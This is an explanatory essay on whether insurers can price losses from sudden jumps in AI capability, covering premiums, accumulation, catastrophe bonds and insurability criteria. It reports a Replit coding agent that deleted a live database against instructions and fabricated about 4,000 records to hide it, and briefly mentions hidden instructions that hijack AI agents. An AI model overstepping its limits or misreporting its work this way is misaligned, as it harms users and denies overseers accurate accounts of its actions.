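# Whether Insurers Can Price Risks From Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

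## How insurers set prices and why a jump in AI capability matters

An insurance customer pays a fixed premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses during a stated period, usually a year. The insurer must set the premium before it knows how many customers will claim or for how much, so it relies largely on records of past claims. This works for house fires and car accidents because their rates change slowly. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes faster. A new model may take over work in which mistakes are expensive, or help criminals break into computers, and that year's losses may then be very different from those of earlier years.

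Insurers already carry some of this risk, mostly without charging for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (AI systems that act with little human supervision) is in policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. The lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business and so has an interest in the outcome.

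### The parts of a premium

An insurer sells a policy before knowing what it will cost to provide, unlike a maker of canned soup, who knows what a can costs before selling it. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices), draws this contrast and defines the premium as the sum of expected losses, the cost of handling claims, other expenses and profit. The profit is partly a cost, because an insurer has to hold capital to pay claims in a bad year, and the investors who supply that capital want a return.

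An insurer's expected loss per policy is frequency, the number of claims per policy, times severity, the average cost of a claim. Coalition, a cyber insurer, found that criminals' takeover of business email accounts produced claims on 0.47% of its policies in 2025, at an average of $27,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. That is an expected loss of about $127 a year per policy. Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026) reported that across all of Coalition's cyber claims, frequency rose 3% that year and severity fell 19%. Expected loss per policy therefore fell by about 17%.

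Insurers also charge more when they are unsure of the probability of a loss, and this extra charge is called the ambiguity loading. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to price a year's cover against a $100,000 loss from fire, flood or hurricane. In one version, two advisory firms agreed that the chance of loss was 1%. In a second, both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in a third, one firm gave 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, the insurers wanted 25% to 30% more when the probability was uncertain. Some of that gap may come from averaging, since the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, a quarter more than 1%. But Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, also found an aversion to ambiguity among actuaries, underwriters (who decide which customers to accept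 and on what terms) and reinsurers. *Ambiguity and Insurance* gives a sound reason for this aversion. In its model, an insurer must keep its chance of ruin acceptably low across a range of estimates, and under fairly general conditions a more ambiguous set of policies needs at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one.

Take an invented policy for a small company. Claims arise on 2% of such policies a year and cost the insurer $100,000 on average. Fixed expenses are $300 per policy, commission and similar costs take 20% of the premium, and the return on capital takes 10%. The insurer adds a quarter of the expected loss for ambiguity. With that loading included, the usual formula, which Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* derives, becomes:

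Premium = (expected loss + ambiguity loading + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = $2,800 ÷ 0.70 = $4,000

| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $2,000 |
| Ambiguity loading | $500 |
| Fixed expenses | $300 |
| Commission and similar costs | $800 |
| Return on capital | $400 |
| Total | $4,000 |

Other terms of the policy affect the insurer's loss. The policy period is how long the cover lasts, here one year. The deductible, say $10,000, is the part of each loss the customer bears. The limit, say $1 million, is the most the insurer will pay.

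The insurer expects to spend $2,000 of each $4,000 premium on claims, a loss ratio of 50%. The rating agency AM Best put the ratio for American cyber insurance as a whole at 53% in 2025, the second yearly rise in a row (Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, 2026). Even so, prices fell in early 2026 for the eighth consecutive quarter. Insurers call this a soft market, a period when capital is plentiful and competition pushes prices down. In a hard market, capital is scarce and prices rise.

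### Pooling and accumulation

An insurer with 100 of these policies expects two claims a year, and four would not be unusual. With 10,000 policies it expects 200, and if the claims are independent, the count will fall between about 172 and 228 in 19 years out of 20. According to IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing*, the risks have to be independent and alike for this to work. More policies then bring actual losses closer to expected losses, and the insurer needs less capital for each policy.

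If all 10,000 customers rely on one software supplier, and the only threat to them is a 2% yearly chance that it fails and stops them all, the expected loss per policy is still $2,000. But in forty-nine years out of fifty, on average, nobody claims, and in the remaining year the insurer owes $1 billion against premiums of $40 million. Selling more of these policies increases the shortfall. Insurers call a build-up of policies that one cause could hit together "accumulation". They limit it by capping their exposure to a common cause, excluding some causes from cover, or buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. For example, a reinsurer might agree to pay the part of the year's losses between $30 million and $60 million. Reinsurance helps less if the same cause hits many of the reinsurer's other clients.

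### Two meanings of "can price"

An insurer can price a risk in a weak sense if it will quote a premium for it. The premium may be a guess with a large margin added, or a competitor's price less 5%, and a low policy limit may be the insurer's main protection.

Pricing a risk in the strong sense means setting a figure that tracks the risk well enough to keep the insurer solvent and to tell safer customers from riskier ones. Both requirements have roots in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), which is still a reference for regulated American rates. Under those principles, a sound price estimates all the future costs of an individual transfer of risk and is not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An inadequate price threatens solvency, and a price that ignores differences between customers invites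 adverse selection, in which careful customers leave because they are overcharged and careless ones stay because they are undercharged.

An insurer can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. One that sells only small limits at high prices may stay solvent without learning which customers are dangerous. A year of low claims doesn't show whether the price was right, because the bad year may not have come yet. Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003) point out that an insurer needs to know the distribution of possible losses both to cover its cost of bearing the risk and to stay solvent, and then ask whether insurance markets can still function when nobody knows that distribution. It is easy to conclude that insurers can price a risk in the weak sense, but the strong sense is harder to meet and is the one that matters for AI.

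### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is large relative to the earlier trend and happens within one policy year. Rapid improvement alone is not a jump, since AI has been improving quickly for years. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task that coding agents can finish without human help doubles about every four months. That is an eightfold rise in a year, and an underwriter who knows the trend in January can plan for it. It would be a jump if the doubling time fell to two months without warning, because task length would then rise sixty-four-fold in a year, eight times what the underwriter had planned for.

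A single enormous claim is a different problem from a jump in AI capability. It can cause an insurer heavy losses that year without changing the chance of the next claim, and pooling and reinsurance exist to deal with it. Wider use of AI is also different, since claims can multiply simply because more companies run the same models. In an index that Trout and colleagues describe, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. In principle, insurers can handle growing use simply by charging for the amount of AI a customer uses, much as some car insurers charge by the mile.

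The invented policy shows why it matters whether claims rise gradually or jump. Suppose the insurer foresees that AI will push the yearly claim rate steadily from 2% in January to 4% in December. The average is 3%, the expected loss is $3,000, and the same formula gives a premium of about $5,800. Customers will dislike the increase, but the premium covers the expected losses. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's principles, actuaries are already expected to allow for future changes in claims, and to use past experience only where it reasonably indicates the future.

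Suppose instead that the insurer expects 2% all year and charges $4,000, but a new model triples the rate to 6% after three months. The average for the year becomes 5%, which raises the expected loss to $5,000 and the loss ratio to 125%. After expenses, the insurer loses $2,100 on each policy, or $21 million on 10,000 of them, and it cannot correct the price until the policies renew. The $500 ambiguity loading and the $400 meant for investors cover less than a third of the extra $3,000 in expected losses.

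In *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, asks "How wrong could we be over a 12-month policy period" before there is a chance to reprice. It wrote the paper after the AI company Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Using its models, CyberCube estimates a 25% chance that a year's loss ratio comes in 10 points above plan, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a low-single-digit percent chance of 30 points, compared with the 75 points added by the step in the example.

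An insurer can charge for the possibility of a jump without foreseeing one. If it gave the tripling a one-in-ten chance each year, it could add $300 to the expected loss on every policy, and over a long enough run those additions would pay for the bad years. One difficulty is that the extra losses would hit every policy in the same year, so pooling wouldn't help and the insurer would need to have the capital ready. The other is justifying a probability of one in ten rather than one in a hundred, and most of the argument about pricing in the strong sense is over this.

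### From AI to an insured loss

A capability jump costs insurers nothing until somebody makes a claim, and claims can arise in several ways.

Attackers can use AI against companies that may use none themselves. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes models that help to write malicious software, compose convincing fraudulent emails and search for weaknesses automatically. It cites a November 2025 report by Anthropic that a state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to run intrusions largely without human intervention. The resulting theft, extortion and lost income fall mainly on cyber policies. Defenders use the same tools to detect intrusions and find flaws, so a more capable model could raise or lower claims.

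Other claims arise from AI that the policyholder has chosen to use. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Trout and colleagues, who describe both cases, distinguish first-party losses, which are damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or operations, from liability to customers and others who sue. If a jump in capability leads companies to give AI more consequential work, its errors can become more expensive even as they become less frequent. Using AI also gives intruders a new way into a company's systems, because instructions hidden in a document or web page can redirect an agent that reads it.

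According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of the market in which businesses buy direct access to AI models. An outage or a defective update at one of them could therefore interrupt thousands of businesses on the same day, and some of those businesses have cover for income lost when a supplier fails. This is the simplest form of the accumulation problem. A jump in capability can make it worse, even without causing an outage, by leading more companies to depend on the same few models.

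Finally, people can sue the developers. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search feature. The company says the statements cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect some wrongful-death suits involving AI to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. Very few companies build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, so an insurer cannot form a large pool of similar customers from them.

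There are three main answers to whether insurers can price a jump that arrives by these routes. The first is that existing insurance can absorb it, because policies last only a year, limits cap each loss, reinsurers carry a share, and insurers will raise prices at renewal as they have after other shocks. The second is that insurers cannot price it in the strong sense, because past claims would no longer predict future ones and a jump may hit most customers at once. The third is that specialised insurers could price much of it by testing AI systems directly instead of waiting for claims, provided governments back the largest losses. Trout and colleagues take this last view, and expect private markets to give limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above it.

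## The case that existing insurance can absorb a jump

On this view, a jump in AI capability would give insurers a bad year of a familiar kind. They would pay more claims than they expected, raise prices at renewal and carry on. Different supporters stress different parts of the argument, but put together it has five premises:

1. AI mostly speeds up kinds of loss that insurers already cover.
2. Defenders gain from AI as well as attackers.
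3. Policies last about a year and carry limits, and reinsurers and bond investors take part of the largest losses.
4. Insurers can change the wording of their policies.
5. People have feared new risks before, and working insurance markets followed.

An insurer could have short policies, flexible wordings and a long record of surviving new risks without knowing how likely a jump is. Premises 3, 4 and 5 therefore support pricing only in the weak sense, though limits also help an insurer stay solvent. Premises 1 and 2 are also relevant to the strong sense, because they concern the number and cost of claims.

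Most people who make this case sell insurance, reinsurance or catastrophe bonds. The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are exceptions. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted".

### Premise 1: known kinds of loss

The reinsurer Swiss Re wrote in *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (September 2026) that AI appears mainly to amplify existing cyber risks rather than create new categories of insured loss. Attackers can use it to find software flaws faster, automate their attacks and write better phishing emails, but victims still claim for ransomware, stolen data and lost income. Ordinary cyber policies may already cover some AI-driven incidents, because an AI model can count as a computer system under the policy's definitions. Airmic, a British association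 of risk managers, says that cyber policies generally cover an attack whatever tools the attacker used.

Cordonnier and Davis (2026), of the reinsurance broker Marsh Re, also say in *Cyber risk in the age of AI* that AI is "compressing timetables" without creating entirely new classes of attack. Swiss Re sells cyber reinsurance and Marsh Re arranges it, so both benefit when customers believe cyber risk is serious but insurable.

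However, a jump can make an insurer's year unprofitable without producing any new kind of claim. The insurer in the earlier example lost money only because familiar claims became three times as frequent. Insurers can estimate the cost of the next ransomware claim fairly well from past ones, but past claims are a poor guide to how many there will be once attacks become easier.

Cordonnier and Davis think the bigger issue is correlation. If attackers find flaws in widely used software more quickly, many policyholders may claim within a short period. They advise insurers to look for suppliers that many of their customers share, test whether their reinsurance would respond to fast-moving events, and consider buying more of it. This is sensible advice for surviving a cluster of claims, but it doesn't help insurers estimate how likely one is. Swiss Re also points out that AI-related cyber claims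 remain limited. That is reassuring about the present trend, but it is little help in judging whether the trend will suddenly change.

### Premise 2: defenders gain too

Jim Williamson, chief executive of Everest, an insurer and reinsurer that sells the cover in question, defended the second premise at an industry conference in June 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). Williamson said that the alarming accounts of Claude Mythos rested on tests against companies with no defences, while Everest and its clients were "deploying excellent tools at scale", many of them improved by AI. Williamson also argued that criminals can borrow what others develop but cannot build a model like Mythos themselves. Williamson accepted that phishing would get a little easier, but thought it extremely unlikely that hackers would use AI to bring down a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure. Williamson concluded that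 "the good guys are holding a lot more of the cards", but called the situation very fluid.

Some evidence supports this case. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper by staff of two international bodies that work with financial supervisors, cites a news report that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in its Firefox browser. The paper also finds that the frequency of cyber claims is stabilising or falling in some parts of the major markets, mainly because insured companies have become better at resisting attacks. For large companies, though, the average cost of a claim is rising.

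The weak point in Williamson's argument is that attackers can use a model without building one. Currat and colleagues describe a lone hacker who used commercial AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take more than 150 gigabytes of data, potentially exposing up to 195 million people. Claude Code, one of the coding agents, generated and ran an estimated 75% of the remote activity. By the time Williamson spoke, Anthropic had also launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use with extra safeguards, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). The claim that criminals lack such tools therefore depends partly on how well those safeguards hold.

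Other insurers are less confident about the timing. Evan Greenberg, chief executive of Chubb, told analysts that Mythos can combine flaws that used to be minor, and that finding a flaw "doesn't mean the patch has been created" (Insurance Journal, *'The Arms Race Is On'*, 2026). In *Project Glasswing*, the insurer Brit says better defence could cause a temporary spike in serious attacks. Governments and skilled criminals hoard secret software flaws, and if they expect defensive AI to find those flaws soon, they have a reason to use them first. Chubb and Brit also sell cyber insurance, so a commercial interest in the subject doesn't determine how confident an insurer is.

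Williamson would presumably repeat the reply already given at the conference, that attackers and defenders were in an arms race before AI, with each side getting ahead for a time, and that the same race continues. But defenders could win over a decade and still lose badly in the year for which the insurer has fixed its price.

If defence kept pace with attack, past claims would remain a reasonable guide to future ones, and insurers could price in the strong sense much as they do now. This premise would greatly strengthen the argument if it could be established. Currat and colleagues think it remains to be seen which side will benefit more. CyberCube doubts that defenders will keep their advantage for long, and was still working with security researchers to find out how AI shifts the balance at each stage of an attack.

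### Premise 3: short policies and limits

Swiss Re estimates that large companies buy cover with limits averaging about $120 million in the United States and $90 million in Europe. Over the past five years, about ten losses a year would have exceeded $120 million, so a limit of that size would have capped what insurers paid. Insurers also restrict what they cover below the limit. Currat and colleagues note that cover for income lost when a supplier fails is not standard, and often applies only to certain kinds of supplier or to suppliers named in the policy. Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as electricity grids and undersea cables.

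Recent outages have cost insurers little compared with their income. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, it disrupted about 70,000 organisations. CyberCube estimated the insured losses at $38 million to $581 million (Risk & Insurance, *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, 2025). The highest estimate is under 4% of the $16.4 billion in premiums that Swiss Re expects cyber insurers worldwide to collect in 2026. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports loss estimates of $100 million to $1 billion for a more recent failure of Microsoft 365. But Amazon's outage was a technical fault, with no attacker trying to spread or prolong it.

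Limits do not reduce the number of customers who claim. In the invented example, an insurer with 10,000 policies could owe up to $10 billion in total. One customer may also be able to claim under several policies, each with its own limit. Chubb warns in a guide for risk managers that an AI incident may trigger cyber, crime, professional liability and directors' liability policies at once. Currat and colleagues call limits, exclusions and similar tools "imperfect accumulation controls".

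Even one year may be too long for an insurer's assumptions to hold. Bitsight, which sells cyber risk data, argues in *After Mythos* that insurers should expect a capability like this to spread during a policy period faster than they allowed for at signing. Insurers can partly make up for this by working with customers between renewals. Carrier Management (2026), in an article on cyber underwriting after Mythos, describes a move towards active surveillance and security partnerships. An insurer that spots a dangerous flaw in March can warn its customers to fix it, which may prevent some claims, but it can't change the price it set in January until the policy renews.

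Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. With a share that small, insurers could remain financially sound after a jump while their customers and uninsured companies bore nearly all of the cost.

### Catastrophe bonds and Mythos

Investors in catastrophe bonds would bear some of the largest insured losses. If a defined disaster occurs, they lose money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. In July 2026 the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber catastrophe bonds could withstand the turbulence from Claude Mythos (Willard 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Man Group has a financial interest in this market because it runs a catastrophe bond fund (Artemis, *Man AHL launches awaited UCITS strategy, the Man Systematic Cat Bonds fund*).

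Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* gives Man Group's two reasons. The bonds pay per occurrence, so a single event has to be large enough to trigger them. Their attachment points, the size of loss at which investors start to lose money, are also high. The Geneva Association (2024), a research body funded by insurers, found that most recent cyber bonds worked this way because investors wanted exposure to extreme but rare events.

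Artemis reports that one early bond, Matterhorn Re, would start paying out when losses across the insurance industry reached $9 billion and would pay in full at $11.5 billion. It was a two-year bond from December 2023, so it had probably matured before Mythos appeared, and other bonds have different triggers. It still shows the scale involved, since the highest estimate for the Microsoft 365 outage was a ninth of the losses needed to trigger it.

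Man Group's argument is much better news for investors than for insurers, because the bond features that protect investors can leave losses with insurers and reinsurers. Suppose a jump led to twenty separate attacks in a year, each costing the industry $500 million. A bond with a $9 billion threshold per event would pay nothing, and insurers and reinsurers would bear the whole $10 billion loss.

Defenders of the bonds can fairly reply that they were not designed for frequent, medium-sized losses, which insurers are supposed to keep and reprice. The bonds would help with one enormous event if investors keep buying them at a price insurers will pay. The evidence that they will is mixed. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that no new cyber bonds of the main tradable type had been issued so far that year, and attributed this to wider conditions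 in insurance and reinsurance. In November the insurer Beazley sought at least $200 million through its fifth such bond, according to Evans' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

### Premise 4: insurers can change the wording

If a risk turns out worse than expected, insurers can redefine what they cover. Garlick (2026), in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*, found in late April that insurers' first response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos focused more on policy wordings and exclusions than on price.

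Cyber insurance offers a precedent. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, some 85% of which came through property policies that neither included nor excluded cyber attacks, known as silent cover. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, began requiring its insurers to say clearly whether each policy covered cyber risks. When British regulators tested insurers against three cyber disaster scenarios in 2022, silent cover made up only about 7% of the gross losses in each, according to Currat and colleagues, down sharply from a 2019 test.

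That was an improvement, but it took five years, and new wording normally helps only with policies that the insurer has yet to write or renew. Supporters can reply that the existing wordings need few urgent changes. Munich Re, which sells both cyber and AI insurance, has called the AI risks in traditional cyber policies "manageable" and sees no need for broad exclusions at this stage. But that reply relies on the first premise, that AI brings more of the same risks. If that premise is false, insurers would need new wordings when they had the least time to introduce them. An exclusion also leaves the risk unpriced, because the customer bears the loss.

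### Premise 5: earlier fears ended in working markets

Abraham and Sharkey base their prediction largely on history. They argue that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI without mentioning it, and that policies explicitly covering AI losses, which now exist only in "tiny bits", will grow as cyber insurance did. They also advise courts and commentators to treat different kinds of AI liability separately. Difficulties with one kind need not spread to bodily injury and property damage, for example, which insurers have long covered.

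Abraham and Sharkey's comparison overstates the size of the U.S. cyber insurance market. They call it a $16.6 billion business "in the U.S. alone", but Swiss Re puts worldwide premiums at $16.4 billion for 2026, with $10.7 billion of that in North America. The market has still grown quickly, with worldwide premiums rising from $3.9 billion in 2017 to an estimated $15.3 billion in 2024, according to Man Group figures reported by Artemis.

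This growth is less clear evidence about price. Currat and colleagues report disagreement over whether insurers charge too much for cyber cover because they are cautious about uncertain losses, or too little because no truly systemic event has yet occurred. A market can grow for years at the wrong price if the event that would expose the error hasn't happened. Supporters can point out that cyber insurance has already survived an unexpected rise of 30 points in average American loss ratios in 2019, after which insurers charged more and tightened their standards. This is good evidence that a market can recover from a shock of that size, but the insurers who sold policies at the start of 2019 had still charged too little for them.

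Abraham and Sharkey's claim is about whether AI insurance will be available as the law and the market develop, and they may well be right. Even if they are, insurers could still have several years of heavy losses along the way.

Some people who want insurers to take on more AI risk don't think insurers can do it alone. In a keynote speech reported by Carrier Management (2026), the insurance executive McGavick said that the contest between attackers and defenders "can be modeled" and that insurers would become irrelevant if they avoided it. McGavick later said that making cyber risk insurable would take a government backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers can carry, because the industry "doesn't have the balance sheet".

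## The case that the risk cannot be priced

Sceptics doubt that insurers could charge enough for the risk or hold enough capital to pay for it. If insurers could do both, a backstop of the kind McGavick wants would be unnecessary. Many sceptics judge whether private insurers can cover a risk using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982.

| Berliner's criterion | What it requires | Likely effect of a capability jump |
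|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses happen by chance, at a rate insurers can estimate | Each loss is still a matter of chance, but the old rate no longer holds |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers could pay the largest loss | One cause may reach more customers at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Could rise or fall |
| Loss frequency | Claims are common enough to learn from, across many similar customers | New claims come too late to set that year's price |
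| Information asymmetry | Customers don't know far more about their risk than the insurer does | Customers may adopt new models mid-year without telling the insurer |
| Adequate premium | The price covers losses and costs, and customers can afford it | The current price is too low, and a safe one may be too expensive |
| Acceptable limits | Customers can buy enough cover | Insurers may cut limits at renewal |
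| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Little change |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Little change, though liability for new uses may be unclear |

The checklist leaves out speed. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), an opinion article about Claude Mythos, argues that insurability depends on time as much as on probability. Losses normally come some time after a risk appears, which lets customers fix weaknesses and insurers adjust prices. An AI model that finds flaws faster than companies can patch them shortens that delay.

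The article also argues that insurance only works when most policyholders avoid a loss, as most homes avoid burglary, and that AI could make losses too common. This argument is less convincing, because insurers routinely cover common losses such as dented cars. In the invented policy, the insurer could have covered a 6% claim rate if it had known about it in January.

### How generative AI scores

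The Geneva Association (2025) applied Berliner's criteria to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, code and other content. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, counts three outright failures, five criteria under strain and one that generative AI meets. The three failures are maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (One list in the CSIS paper names loss frequency instead of average loss, but its detailed discussion agrees with the Geneva Association.)

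The maximum loss is hard to estimate because a defect in one model could affect every company that uses it. CSIS concludes that without a stable average loss, "the premium is a guess", and the cases it cites vary widely in size. False content produced by AI systems led to a loss of 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada and a $25 million fraud at the engineering firm Arup, where criminals impersonated executives with AI-generated video. CSIS also lists a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic.

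That conclusion is too strong. A refund, a fraud, a defamation claim and a copyright settlement would be very different losses even without AI, and insurers would normally price them separately. The examples show that "generative AI" is too broad a category to have one average loss, but the average may still be knowable for a narrower category, such as mistakes by customer-service chatbots.

Information asymmetry is a stronger argument that the risk cannot be priced. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market found that insurers collected little data on how customers used AI, and that most respondents based their answers on opinion. A customer that knows its AI system is unreliable has more reason to buy cover, and less reason to improve the system once it is insured. A capability jump adds another gap in knowledge, because the customer probably doesn't know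 what next year's models will do either, and their developer, which knows most, may not be a party to the policy.

The Geneva Association is more cautious about its ratings than some people who cite them, calling them inherently subjective. It says that insuring generative AI is possible with specialised products and better risk assessment, and urges insurers to test products now instead of waiting for perfect data. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, describe the same assessment and expect insurers to learn by experience, as they did with cyber risk. That is plausible for a risk that changes slowly enough for experience to remain useful.

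The Geneva Association also finds that traditional AI, built for narrow tasks such as classification, meets the criteria relatively well because its risks are more predictable. A jump that lets companies use AI for a much wider range of work will probably make the risk harder to insure. But the assessment rated generative AI in general and did not test the effect of a sudden improvement.

### What model tests leave out

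An insurer without useful claims records could try to learn from tests of the models themselves. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in June 2026 that the usual tests are inadequate (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). It said that benchmarks, which score models on fixed tasks, show what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether its failures would affect many customers at once.

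Suppose two models each give a wrong answer 1% of the time, and each wrong answer costs the same. One model's mistakes are scattered among customers throughout the year, while the other makes the same mistake for every customer on the same few days. Both models could score 99% on a benchmark, and the expected losses would be equal, but the insurer would need far more capital to cover the second model.

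Even benchmark scores may be misleading, because developers increasingly shape models around the tests. Gallagher Re warns, according to Global Reinsurance, that a model can score highly and still invent facts or make inconsistent decisions. Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, adds that models can become more alike when developers chase the same benchmarks, which would make shared failures more likely.

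Some models are also closed to most testers. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a vetted group of partners, and Pocock treats models restricted in this way as a new category of frontier model. Pocock says that if no independent party can evaluate a model, "it cannot be meaningfully priced", and insurers will charge for uncertainty instead of the actual risk.

Restricted access doesn't rule out independent testing altogether. Pocock's own article cites an evaluation of Mythos by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Capability tests are also more useful for some kinds of cover than Gallagher Re's criticism suggests. An insurer covering a company against errors by its own AI needs to know how often the model fails, but for cover against hackers, what a model can do when it works matters more.

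Gallagher Re wants tests with real-world inputs and deliberate attacks, repeated as developers update their models. Such tests would help insurers price AI that already exists. But a policy sold in January also covers losses from a model released in June, and the insurer can't test that model when it sets the price. At best, tests of earlier models could help the insurer estimate how large the next improvement will be.

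### Dependence on a few models

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which AI risks insurers already accept. They compared 55 threats, including invented facts, deepfake fraud and hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently classified each combination from public material, with AI models helping to find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

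| Public position on the threat | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Neither clearly covered nor excluded | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not relevant, or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

The classification relies partly on marketing. If an insurer advertises on its website that a product covers invented facts, the researchers count the product as covering them, even though the contract might not pay. They therefore treat 243 as an upper bound.

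They also judge individual risks against six criteria adapted from Berliner's. Invented facts meet all six, as does model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. This result is more favourable than the Geneva Association's verdict on generative AI as a whole, and it supports the view that insurers should price AI risks separately.

Dependence on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other products run, is much harder to insure. Leung and colleagues call it the only genuinely new limit to insurability among the threats they studied. A failure is still random from the customers' point of view, and developers' incident reports give some idea of how likely it is. But every company using the model could have a loss at the same time, and the total grows with the number of users. They conclude that customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover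 the worst case, and they found no insurance product that covers these combined losses.

The earlier example of a shared software supplier, whose failure would cost the insurer $1 billion, shows why the premium could be so high. If the insurer holds about $1 billion in capital to pay the claims, and investors want a 10% yearly return, that capital costs $100 million a year, or $10,000 for each of the 10,000 customers. That is five times the expected loss per customer.

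Large reinsurers might accept a lower return, because they can use some of the same capital to support unrelated risks. Insurers can also cap their losses by setting policy limits and selling fewer policies, so their maximum loss is bounded, contrary to what Leung and colleagues suggest. Both measures leave more of the risk with customers.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, similarly says that insurers might afford a very large loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. He calls the latter "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Companies such as CyberCube already model failures of shared suppliers, but they have no record of a foundation-model failure on that scale.

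Leung and colleagues say their argument would be weakened if a failure at a major AI provider caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting insurance. The closest evidence comes from other technology companies. Rosanes reports that an outage at one provider in November 2025 caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion in losses, yet American cyber insurance prices were still falling early the next year. This suggests that insurers can withstand an expensive shared outage, at least when customers bear most of the cost. A longer outage, or one that an attacker was trying to spread, could be much worse for insurers.

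Dependence on a few models would be a problem even if those models never improved. A jump in capability makes this risk harder to price because it weakens the only source of information about probability that Leung and colleagues think insurers have. If companies start giving AI much more important work, insurers won't be able to tell from records of earlier outages how much the next one will cost.

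### When the loss is too large for private capital

In September 2026, the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics (LSE) said that pandemics, "extreme cyber accumulation" and wider infrastructure failures "by definition" exceed what private insurers can bear. Hinton (2026) describes the study behind the statement in *Swiss Re*, an article for Cyber Insurance News. The researchers used a language model to classify the risks that 91 of the largest American companies disclosed in 2019 and 2026. The share of companies naming AI and new technology rose from 40% to 69%, and the average number of links that companies drew between risks rose by 24%.

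Those figures show that companies increasingly see their risks as connected, but they don't measure how much insurers could pay. The statement about capacity is also hard to disprove, because any cyber disaster that private insurers could afford might not count as "extreme". Trout and colleagues estimate that private cover for AI catastrophes almost disappears above about $50 billion. That estimate is more useful because other people can check it.

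A shortage of capital is a separate problem from not knowing the odds. Insurers could know exactly how likely a $1 trillion loss was and still be unable to pay it, and they could survive a $100 million loss even if they had no idea how likely it was. A jump in AI capability could cause either problem, but public money for the largest losses would directly solve only the shortage of capital.

### Charging for what nobody knows

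The main reply to the sceptics is that insurers routinely quote for poorly understood risks and charge extra for them. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices when the probabilities of failure were ambiguous than when they were precise. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Kunreuther had found the same aversion to ambiguity for unlikely losses, whether people set prices as buyers or as sellers.

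Part of this extra charge makes sense. If an insurer with 10,000 policies thinks the true claim rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, it expects 200 claims on average, but the actual number will probably be near 100 or near 300. That range is much wider than it would be if the insurer knew the rate was 2%, and selling more policies won't narrow it, so the insurer needs more capital.
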